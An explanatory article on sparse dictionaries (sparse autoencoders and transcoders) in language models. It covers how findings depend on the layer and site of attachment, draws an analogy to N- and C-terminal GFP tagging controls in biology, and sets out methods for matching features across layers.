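# How findings from sparse dictionaries depend on the layer and site where the dictionary is attached

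## Sparse dictionaries and the places where they are attached

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to break a neural network's internal activations into parts a person can interpret. Each activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number in it seldom corresponds to anything with a name. The dictionary represents the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a set of many thousands. Each direction belongs to a feature, which has its own activation on every token of text (a word or a piece of one), a single number that is usually zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a feature in the language model GPT-2 small that activates most strongly on the tokens "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", and they interpret it as a feature for European, mainly Polish,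 surnames.

Researchers usually train a dictionary on activations from one place in the network, its attachment site, but they tend to describe the features it finds as features of the whole network. A dictionary trained at another site may or may not find the same features, depending on how the sites are related and what the dictionary was trained to reconstruct.

Researchers usually build dictionaries because of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that some directions must overlap, and a readout along one also picks up those it overlaps with. If features are rarely active, this interference is small enough to tolerate. Individual neurons may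 then respond to several unrelated things, which makes them a poor unit of analysis. Directions from a dictionary that has more directions than the space has dimensions are plausibly a better one. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so a dictionary's estimates of them usually can't be checked against a known answer. A feature that is easy to describe in words may not be one the network uses. The survey also cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from a random start scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Good scores at two sites are therefore weak evidence that both dictionaries have found the same features, or any that belong to the network.

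### One transformer layer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of fixed width and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the present one. The MLP works on each token separately. Dunefsky and colleagues write the layer as two additions, which in slightly lighter notation are

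$$u_l = r_{l-1} + a_l, \qquad r_l = u_l + m_l .$$

Here $r_{l-1}$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l$, $a_l$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_l = \text{MLP}_l(u_l)$ is the MLP's output, computed from $u_l$, the vector after $a_l$ has been added. The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of every block so far. A direction that layer 3 wrote can therefore still be present at layer 12, mixed with the contributions of the layers in between.

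The four letters correspond to the four usual attachment sites:

- the residual stream after the layer, $r_l$, which holds everything accumulated up to that point;
- the attention output, $a_l$;
- the MLP input, $u_l$, which is the residual stream partway through the layer;
- the MLP output, $m_l$, which holds only what this one block adds.

Most real networks rescale the vector before each block, so the MLP reads a normalised copy of $u_l$. The Pythia models, which appear often in this literature, run attention and MLP in parallel, so their MLP reads $r_{l-1}$ instead of $u_l$.

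Dictionary builders also differ in exactly where they attach a dictionary within a layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large public collection from Google DeepMind, attaches its MLP-output dictionaries after the block's closing normalisation, to the vector that is added to the residual stream. It attaches its attention dictionaries earlier, to the concatenated outputs of the heads, before the final linear map into the residual stream. A direction learned there has to pass through that map before it can be compared with a residual-stream direction. The label "attention output, layer 12" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the vector before or after the map.

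### Autoencoders and transcoders

The commonest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds the same vector that it reads. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than $n$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, the pattern used to detect it. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) distinguish an "encoder view" of a feature, which concerns what inputs activate it and how strongly, from a "decoder view", which concerns the geometry of the directions. A comparison between two dictionaries can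 use either view, and the results may differ.

The function $\sigma$ makes the result sparse. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative entries to zero, together with a penalty on the total size of the activations. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The average of that number over many tokens is called L0, and it is the standard measure of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained their JumpReLU dictionaries to minimise

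$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

where the first term is reconstruction error, the second counts active features, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. He and colleagues took a mixed course. They trained with TopK and afterwards swapped in a fixed threshold chosen so that $K$ features are active on average. With the threshold in place, a feature no longer falls silent merely because others on the same token are stronger.

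A dictionary's L0 and its width (the number of features) both affect which features it learns, wherever it is attached. A broad feature in a narrow dictionary often splits into several finer ones in a wider dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Differences between a narrow dictionary at one site and a wide one at another may therefore come from width as well as site.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts the output:

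$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the loss $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$ in the version of Dunefsky and colleagues. An SAE describes a state of the network. A transcoder describes a step of computation, and so it has two attachment points, with encoder directions that belong to the MLP input and decoder directions that belong to the MLP output. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared the readability of transcoder features with that of SAE features in Pythia-410M, they had to decide which SAE counted as being in the same place. They chose one trained on MLP inputs, because they were judging features by the text that activates them, and activation depends on the encoder alone.

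The attraction of transcoders is that they make it easier to trace circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behaviour. To follow the influence of one SAE feature on another through an MLP, an analyst has to deal with a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds only for the input at hand. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $j$ in a later layer $l'$, on the same token, is

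$$z_i^{(l)} \,\bigl( d_i^{(l)} \cdot e_j^{(l')} \bigr),$$

the activation of the earlier feature times the dot product of its decoder direction $d_i$ with the later feature's encoder direction $e_j$. Only the activation depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends.

Several variants recur in the public collections. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output so that the features don't have to represent the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour. In the paper's tests, this lowered reconstruction error without making the features harder to interpret. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders span multiple layers. In a crosscoder, several layers share one set of feature activations, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to the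 MLP outputs of its own layer and later ones.

### Reading activations and splicing them in

A researcher can use a trained dictionary in two ways, and should say which one supports a claim about a feature. In the first, the researcher runs the network unchanged, copies the activations at one site, and computes $f(x)$ from them. Findings such as "this feature is active on surnames" come from this kind of reading.

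The other use is splicing, in which the researcher stops the forward pass at the site, replaces $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and runs the later layers on that. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, so the later layers receive the transcoder's prediction instead of the MLP's real output. The later layers lose whatever the dictionary failed to capture, which is the difference $x - \hat{x}$. Splicing measures how much of the relevant information the dictionary holds, usually by the rise in the network's next-token prediction loss, which Lieberum and colleagues call delta loss. They pair it with the fraction of variance unexplained, which needs no splicing and is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation.

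Lieberum and colleagues found a consistently higher delta loss for dictionaries on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, while the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly comparable across the three sites. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, so an error there affects everything downstream, whereas a single block's output is typically a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the total. If a dictionary spliced into the residual stream disrupts some behaviour and one spliced in at the MLP output does not, the contrast may therefore reflect how much errors matter at each site, and have nothing to do with which features the two dictionaries contain.

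Activation scaling and the definition of reconstruction quality also affect comparisons. The size of raw activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Both 2024 collections rescaled activations during training and then folded the scale back into the published weights, so a feature activation of 5 at one layer is not comparable in strength to a 5 at another. The collections also compute reconstruction quality differently. *Llama Scope* divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the average activation. Where the average is large, this makes reconstruction look better than it would under the definition in *Gemma Scope*.

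### Public suites of dictionaries

Until 2024, outsiders could hardly compare sites in a large language model, because the big dictionaries were each attached at a single point in a proprietary network. The two best known, listed by He and colleagues, were Anthropic's on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's at about five sixths of the depth of GPT-4, both on the residual stream. Training a full set of dictionaries across layers and sites takes a lot of computation and storage. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computation as went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

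That suite covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), with one set of transcoders for the 2B model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions at different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues remark that many of its roughly 30 million features probably overlap, which is partly a guess about how far dictionaries at different sites agree. For the 2B model, dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features exist at all layers and all three sites, but those with one million features exist only on the residual stream of layers 5, 12 and 19. Llama Scope, which He and colleagues published two months later, covers the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B more evenly, with two widths at each of four positions per layer (the same three and a transcoder), for 256 dictionaries in all.

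Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025, extended the approach to the Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists SAEs at the same three sites and skip transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes. It also lists crosscoders over four layers of each model and, for the two smallest models only, cross-layer transcoders.

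At those four layers, chosen at roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the depth, the range of widths and sparsity levels is much larger, and for one combination of width and L0 the suite includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Comparing these shows how much two dictionaries at the *same* site disagree, which is the baseline needed to interpret a disagreement between sites. The suite is less convenient for comparing neighbouring layers. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for the 4-billion-parameter chat version, advises anyone who is not doing full circuit analysis to use dictionaries from the four-layer folders, which for that model cover layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Comparing layer 12 with layer 13 requires the every-layer folders, which offer two widths and two sparsity levels.

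Other groups have released narrower sets. Paulo and colleagues published skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues made for Qwen 3 in 2025, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists those beside cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the largest addition of 2026, a set of layer-by-layer SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Some of these models are mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. According to Qwen's model card, the SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model are attached to the residual stream at all 64 layers, with exactly 50 features active per token. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, a software library's listing for one of the mixture-of-experts models,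 shows the same placement. Dictionaries attached only to the residual stream can be used to compare layers, but not to compare the residual stream with the MLP output.

| Suite | Described by | Networks | At every layer | At selected layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | SAEs at three sites (2B, 9B); transcoders (2B) | widest residual-stream SAEs; all SAEs for 27B |
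| Llama Scope, 2024 | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs at three sites; transcoders | none |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs at three sites; skip transcoders; cross-layer transcoders spanning all layers (270M, 1B) | crosscoders; extra widths; seed replicates |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, several sizes | residual-stream SAEs | none listed |

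### A feature at layer 12

Suppose the residual-stream SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that is active on Polish surnames. What should a researcher expect to find in the residual-stream SAE at layer 13, or in the SAE trained on the MLP output of layer 12?

The residual stream at layer 13 is $r_{13} = r_{12} + a_{13} + m_{13}$, so the surname direction is still there unless $a_{13}$ and $m_{13}$ cancel it. A layer 13 dictionary of the same width and L0 should have a good chance of finding it again. If it does not, the network may have erased the direction, the second dictionary may have split the feature into finer ones, or the two training runs may have reached different solutions from different random starts.

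For the MLP output, whether a dictionary should contain a feature depends on which layers wrote it. If the MLP of layer 12 wrote the surname direction, a good dictionary on $m_{12}$ should contain it and one on $r_{11}$ should not. If layer 4 wrote it and later layers left it unchanged, we should not expect $m_{12}$ to contain it, and a dictionary there that lacks the feature is correct. Layer 12 may also add to a direction that was already present. Only measurement can show how often each case occurs in a real network. McDougall and colleagues list the comparison between layers as an open problem, asking whether there are persistent features that one can match from one layer to the next.

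## The tag-swap control in biology and what its counterpart in networks requires

Cell biologists often find out where a protein works by fusing it to a fluorescent tag and looking for the glow under a microscope. The usual tag is green fluorescent protein (GFP), a chain of 238 amino acids. It can be attached to either the N-terminus, the end of the protein chain that the cell makes first, or the C-terminus, the end it makes last. The microscope shows where the tagged protein is, but the natural protein may be somewhere else. Researchers therefore sometimes make one version with the tag at each end and compare where the two appear.

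A tag can mislead researchers by disrupting a protein's sorting or folding. Cells sort many proteins by a targeting signal, a short stretch of the chain that determines which compartment the protein goes to, and a tag next to the signal can hide it. GFP at the N-terminus is made first and folds first, which may disturb the folding of the rest of the chain. The fusion may then end up in the wrong compartment, or the cell may contain too little of it to see. Moving the tag to the other end removes some of these problems and can introduce others.

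### How often the two ends disagree

Palmer and Freeman (2004), in *Investigation Into the use of C- and N-terminal GFP Fusion Proteins*, fused GFP to each end of 16 proteins and expressed the fusions in human kidney cells. All 16 C-terminal fusions were visible, in places that fitted earlier studies or software predictions. Of the N-terminal fusions, six appeared in the same place as their C-terminal counterparts, five appeared somewhere else, and five did not appear at all. MARKL1, for example, was in the mitochondria with the C-terminal tag and in the nucleus with the N-terminal one. Four of the ten proteins whose N-terminal fusions failed have a known or predicted targeting signal at that end, which supports the idea that the tag was hiding it. The test for the C-terminal fusions was fairly lenient, though, since only seven of the 12 proteins with a recorded location matched it exactly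 and the other five were only similar.

Sixteen proteins are too few to show how often the choice of end matters across a whole cell. Gameiro, Juárez-Núñez and colleagues (2024), in *Genome-wide conditional degron libraries for functional genomics*, had to choose an end for a collection of yeast strains in which a chemical triggers the destruction of the tagged protein. For each of 5,247 genes, they made one strain with a tag about the size of GFP at the protein's N-terminus and another with the tag at its C-terminus, then grew the two together to see which outcompeted the other. Counting only fitness differences above 5%, the N-terminal tag resulted in the less fit strain for 434 proteins and the C-terminal tag for 204. The other 88% or so showed no difference above that threshold.

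Gameiro and colleagues then compared these results with locations from older GFP collections. Among essential genes (those yeast cannot live without), the two tagged versions had different locations for 6% of the proteins with no fitness difference, 11% of those that did worse with the N-terminal tag, and 25% of those that did worse with the C-terminal tag. Loss of fitness and change of location tend to go together, but even in the last group, three quarters of the proteins appeared in the same place with either tag. Gameiro and colleagues think the true association is stronger, because for 636 proteins they had placed the N-terminal tag after the predicted signal to avoid hiding it.

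The C-terminal tag is less reliable for some kinds of protein. Weill, Arakel and colleagues (2018), in *Creating a systematic database of secretory pathway proteins*, studied yeast proteins of the membrane system that sorts and exports material, many of which have an anchor or a retrieval signal at the C-terminus. Tags at the two ends gave the same location for 110 proteins and different ones for 63, and another 57 had a clear location only with the N-terminal tag. Ypt32, which works at the Golgi apparatus, appeared there with the N-terminal tag but in the cytosol and nucleus with the C-terminal one. However, the N-terminal strains also had a different promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how much of a protein the cell makes, so some of the 57 proteins may have become visible because there was more of them.

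The largest comparison is in *Genome-wide subcellular protein map for the flagellate parasite Trypanosoma brucei* (Billington, Halliday and colleagues, 2023), a study of the parasite that causes African trypanosomiasis. Billington and colleagues tagged 7,766 proteins, over three quarters of them at both ends. Tags at the two ends showed similar locations in more than 70% of cases and clearly conflicting ones in 2%. In most of the rest, one tag gave no detectable signal. Agreement was better than in the smaller studies, but Billington and colleagues had left out N-terminal tags where software predicted a targeting signal, which avoided many of the likely failures.

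They also made most fusions only once and treated the two ends as replicates of each other. This saves a great deal of work, but it mixes the effect of the end with chance errors in making the fusions. Separating them requires knowing how well two versions with the tag at the *same* end agree. In *Fluorescence Intensity of Protein Tags Is Dependent on Their Subcellular Location*, the researchers attached a green tag and a red tag to the N-terminus of the same enzyme, put both versions into the same cells, and expected almost complete overlap. The average correlation between the green and red signals, over 36 cells, was 0.81. If an N-terminal and a C-terminal version of that enzyme correlated at 0.78, we would have little reason to attribute the difference to the end. Gameiro and colleagues did measure their noise, by competing a pair of strains with no tagged protein 92 times, and used the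 result to decide how small a difference they could trust.

### What agreement and disagreement establish

If both versions appear in the same place, the location probably doesn't depend on which end has the tag. It may still be wrong, because the same problem can affect both versions. Palmer and Freeman found the receptor IL17BR in the endoplasmic reticulum, an internal membrane network, with either tag, whereas the database they consulted placed it at the cell's outer membrane. Both fusions add a bulky extra protein, and researchers often make cells produce both in unnatural amounts. *Reassessment of the roles of coronin proteins as actin effectors* reports that GFP-tagged coronin 1, made from introduced DNA, overlapped more with the cell's actin filaments than the natural protein did. Two tagged versions could both shift in this way and still appear in the same place.

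Ruling out a shared fault requires a comparison with the untagged protein. Gameiro and colleagues' main experiment could not detect a tag that was equally harmful at either end of the protein, because neither strain would have outcompeted the other. They therefore also grew 45 randomly chosen pairs against an untagged strain, and found no protein that both tags impaired. To check a protein's location, researchers usually compare the tagged protein with antibody staining, which can show the natural protein without a fusion. *Immunofluorescence and fluorescent-protein tagging show high correlation for protein localization* (2013) compared the two methods for more than 500 human proteins and found the same distribution for 80% of them. It also found systematic differences between N-terminal and C-terminal tags.

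Antibodies can bind to the wrong protein, and in this comparison the stained cells were fixed and dead while the tagged ones were alive. Tags have different faults, so agreement between the two methods is better evidence than agreement between two tags. The 80% also depends on how one counts partial agreement, since about 60% of the proteins were in more than one compartment. The Human Protein Atlas's *Increasing reliability by co-localization* (2015) describes three grades of agreement, "identical", "similar" and "dissimilar", where "similar" means that both methods show the same location but one method also shows another. Counting matching features in two dictionaries also requires a rule for partial matches.

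When the two versions disagree, researchers need other evidence to decide between them. Chen, Yu and Xiao (2017), in *Cytosolic and Nuclear Co-localization of Betalain Biosynthetic Enzymes in Tobacco*, found four plant enzymes in the chloroplasts, among other places, when the tag was at the N-terminus. Software had mostly predicted otherwise, so they moved the tag to the C-terminus for "arbitration", and the chloroplast signal disappeared for three of the four enzymes. The second tag might equally have caused the error, so their conclusion also depended on the predictions. Lee, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *The Ycx1 protein encoded by the yeast YDL206W gene*, relied on what was already known about tags. Their two versions overlapped with the same markers but did not look identical. They judged the N-terminal version more accurate because C-terminal tags are known to trap membrane proteins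 in the endoplasmic reticulum.

The two tagged versions can also show different locations and both be right. In the parasite that Billington and colleagues studied, the N-terminal and C-terminal tags on a very large protein called p197 marked two different, adjacent structures. The researchers propose that the protein is long enough to reach from one structure to the other, so each tag shows where one end lies.

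### How dictionaries differ from tags

Comparing two tags makes sense because both fusions contain the same protein, which should be in the same place. Two layers of a network contain different information because the blocks between them change the residual stream, so even perfect dictionaries at the two layers should disagree to some extent. In this respect the dictionaries resemble the two tags on p197 more than a tag that hides a targeting signal.

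A tag changes the protein it is attached to, but a dictionary that reads copied activations leaves the network unchanged, so a researcher can compare any modified run with an unmodified one. The closest counterpart to a tag that harms its protein is splicing the dictionary's reconstruction into the network, which changes what the later layers receive. The antibody that detects the untagged protein has no counterpart, because although the untouched activations are available in full, nobody has an independent list of the features in them.

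Dictionaries at two sites can disagree for four reasons. The most interesting is real computation between the sites. The blocks in between may create a feature, erase one, or combine several into a new one, and the change should be visible when two good dictionaries are compared.

Random variation in training can produce the same appearance. A dictionary starts from random directions, so a different start can lead to different features even if the site, data and settings are identical.

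A third possibility is that the dictionaries differ in sparsity or objective. Width and L0 affect which features a dictionary learns, so a researcher who compares a narrow SAE at one layer with a wide one at another has changed both layer and width, as Weill and colleagues changed both the tag and the promoter. A transcoder and an SAE have different targets, so they may learn different features even where they read the same vector.

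The last source is the disturbance from splicing the dictionary's reconstruction into the network. It matters when researchers compare features by their effects on the network, because later layers also respond to reconstruction errors, and how strongly they respond depends on the site.

### Two sites, with replicates at each

A single dictionary at each site gives one measure of agreement, and all four sources can affect it. So the design has to hold some of them fixed and measure another.

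Sparsity and objective are the easiest to hold fixed. The dictionaries at both sites should have the same type, width and L0, and should train on the same text for equally long. However, 50 active features may describe one site well and another poorly, in which case the researcher can match L0 or reconstruction error but not both. Training at several sparsity levels shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is matched. When an SAE is compared with a transcoder, the objectives cannot match, so any difference between the two may come from either the site or the objective.

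The researcher can keep splicing out of the comparison by reading all activations from unmodified runs. Measuring effects requires an intervention, but the researcher can add the reconstruction error back. The later layers then receive $\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x$, the original vector, until the researcher changes a feature.

Random variation is impossible to remove, so the design measures it with seed replicates, dictionaries that differ only in their random start. Let $A(D, D')$ be the fraction of features in dictionary $D$ that have a match in $D'$ under some fixed rule. With replicates $D_{s,1}, D_{s,2}, \dots$ at each site $s$, the researcher computes

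$$w_s = \text{average of } A(D_{s,i}, D_{s,j}) \text{ over } i \neq j, \qquad c = \text{average of } A(D_{1,i}, D_{2,j}) \text{ over all } i, j .$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the rates of agreement within each site, and $c$ is the rate across sites. If the choice of site made no difference, a dictionary from the other site would be like another replicate, and $c$ would equal both $w_1$ and $w_2$ apart from sampling error. If $c$ is clearly lower and everything else is matched, that is evidence of a difference between the sites.

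| Comparison | What differs | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two replicates at one site | random start | variation in training |
| Two L0 values or widths at one site | random start, sparsity or size | effect of the settings |
| Matched dictionaries at two sites | random start, site | difference between sites, once the first row is known |
| Two replicates at one site, each spliced in | random start, errors passed to later layers | how far effects vary without a change of site |

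The smallest version of the design needs four dictionaries, two at each site. That gives one pair within each site and four pairs across sites, so the within-site baselines are less certain than the cross-site figure they are meant to calibrate. Three replicates per site give three pairs within each site and nine across. The nine are not independent, because each dictionary appears in three of them, so an error estimate should resample whole dictionaries rather than pairs.

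The seed replicates in Gemma Scope 2 make parts of this design possible without new training, but only for layers several steps apart. Comparing neighbouring layers with their own baselines would require training new dictionaries.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each of two sites has 20,000 features that a dictionary could learn, and each trained dictionary learns a random 12,000 of them. All numbers in this example are invented. Any feature in one dictionary has a 60% chance of appearing in a second dictionary trained at the same site, so replicates share 60% of their features.

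Suppose also that 15,000 of the 20,000 features exist at both sites. Of the 12,000 features in a dictionary at site 1, three quarters, or 9,000, exist at site 2. A dictionary there will have learned 60% of those, or 5,400, and that is 45% of the 12,000. A researcher who knows only the two rates of agreement can work back to the three quarters:

$$\frac{c}{w} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75 .$$

Agreement between the sites is 75% of what is attainable. Without replicates, the researcher would have seen only that 55% of the features had no match and might have concluded that the two layers do mostly different things.

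The calculation assumed that replicates agree equally well at both sites. If replicates at site 2 shared 80% of their features instead, and the other rates stayed the same, the estimated overlap would depend on which site's features were being counted. A site 1 feature that also exists at site 2 would have an 80% chance of turning up in a dictionary there, so the estimated share of site 1's features that exist at site 2 would be 0.45/0.80, or 56%. The estimated share of site 2's features that exist at site 1 would be 0.45/0.60, or 75%. It is better to report $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ separately, because a single ratio hides this difference.

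A more serious problem is that some features are easier to learn than others. Suppose half of each dictionary's features appear with every random start, and each of the rest has a one in five chance of appearing again. Replicates then share 60% of their features, made up of the reliable half and a fifth of the rest. If agreement across sites is 45%, site 2 could have 90% of the reliable features and none of the unreliable ones, or 70% of the reliable features and all of the unreliable ones. In the first case 45% of a site 1 dictionary's features exist at site 2, and in the second 85% do, but the ratio of cross-site agreement to replicate agreement is 75% in both. With several replicates, the researcher can partly correct for this by calculating agreement separately for the features that keep recurring.

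Accidental matches distort the ratio too. A feature compared with tens of thousands of others may resemble one of them by chance. If 10% of features matched by accident in every comparison, a rough correction would subtract that from both rates, giving (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 70%. Matching against a dictionary with its activations shuffled across tokens gives an estimate of the accidental rate. The threshold for a match also matters, since a stricter one lowers both rates, but not necessarily in proportion. A result is much more convincing if it holds across a range of thresholds.

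Even a ratio of 100% would not show that the network uses the shared features. The dictionaries have the same design and training text, so they may have the same errors, just as both tags may have put IL17BR in the wrong place. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires evidence other than a match in another dictionary, such as whether changing the feature alters the network's output as its interpretation predicts.

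## Matching separately trained dictionaries across layers

Most comparisons between layers use SAEs trained separately on each layer's residual stream. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 500 at layer 12 has no particular connection to feature 500 at layer 13. Researchers therefore need a rule for matching features before they can count how many two layers share, and different rules can give different counts for the same two dictionaries.

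### Three matching rules

One-to-one assignment pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine between two features' decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all of them. Because every feature gets a partner, the method also pairs features that have no real counterpart, and researchers exclude these pairs by requiring a minimum cosine.

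Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature at one layer with the most similar feature at the other, even if that feature is already paired with another. It takes less compute than one-to-one matching and can represent two features merging into one, but the result depends on which layer the search starts from.

Activation correlation ignores the weights. The researcher runs the same text through the network, records the activations of both features on every token, and computes the Pearson correlation between them:

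$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \bigl(z_i(t) - \bar z_i\bigr)\bigl(z'_j(t) - \bar z'_j\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(z_i(t) - \bar z_i\bigr)^2 \, \sum_t \bigl(z'_j(t) - \bar z'_j\bigr)^2}} .$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ at one layer, $z'_j(t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the other layer, and the bars mark averages. Unlike the cosine, this measure doesn't require a direction to mean the same thing at both layers. But it requires a lot of text, because a rare feature may be active only a few times in a million tokens.

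Suppose dictionaries A and B have three features each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A1 and B1 are the most similar pair, but one-to-one assignment doesn't match them. Matching A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total similarity of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.40. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead gives 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.15 = 1.97, the highest total of the six possible pairings. A1 is only 0.05 less similar to B2 than to B1, whereas the difference for A2 is 0.62. Nearest-neighbour matching from A matches both A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B2. Starting from B, it matches B1 and B2 to A1, and B3 to A3.

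The number of "shared" features then depends on the rule and on the minimum cosine:

| Minimum cosine | One-to-one assignment | Nearest neighbour, from A | Nearest neighbour, from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.91 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.93 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

At the 0.70 threshold, the counts are the same but the pairs differ. A researcher who counted only mutual nearest neighbours would keep only the pair A1 and B1 and report one shared feature at all three thresholds.

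Conflicts like the one over B1 seem uncommon when both dictionaries come from the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that either weight-based rule matched essentially the same share of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured an overlap of 0.978 between the two sets of matched features, where 1 would mean identical sets. The choice of rule could matter more between layers, where the network may split or merge features.

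Papers also differ in how strictly they define a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports counts under two definitions. The looser one requires a feature's decoder direction to have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its closest match in the other dictionary. The stricter one also requires the encoder direction to exceed that threshold and to have the same closest match. Paulo and Belrose use the stricter definition and Gerasimov and colleagues use the looser one, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

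Matching by correlation is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 on six tokens. A feature at the next layer with activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0 correlates with it perfectly, because correlation ignores scale. Another with activations 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 matches it on the strongest token but is inactive on the weaker one, so their correlation is only 0.88. With a threshold of 0.95, the first and third features would count as unrelated.

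### Matching weights in Gemma 2

Two early studies of feature matching, both from October 2024, used different rules and came to rather different conclusions. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a one-to-one method called SAE Match and applied it to the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B in Gemma Scope, each with about 16,000 features. The method needs only the published weights. For the decoder directions $d_i$, it looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance, which expands to

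$$\sum_i \bigl\lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert d_j^B \rVert^2 - 2 \sum_i d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B .$$

The first two sums are the same for every pairing, so minimising the distance means maximising the total of the dot products. If all directions have length 1, the dot products are cosines, and maximising their total is the assignment rule from the example. Balagansky and colleagues matched on encoder and decoder weights together. Matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well, but matching on encoder weights alone worked much worse.

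The vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, which makes raw weights at different layers harder to compare. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, so each feature has its own threshold $\theta_i$. Balagansky and colleagues observed that the thresholds rise along with the length of the vectors, while the decoder directions stay about the same length. They therefore moved each threshold into the weights, a step they call folding:

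$$e_i' = e_i / \theta_i, \qquad b_i' = b_i / \theta_i, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1,$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder direction and $b_i$ its bias. Folding divides the activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies the decoder direction by the same number, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The folded direction $\theta_i d_i$ is the smallest contribution the feature can make when it is active. Matching folded weights therefore takes into account how strongly a feature writes as well as where it points.

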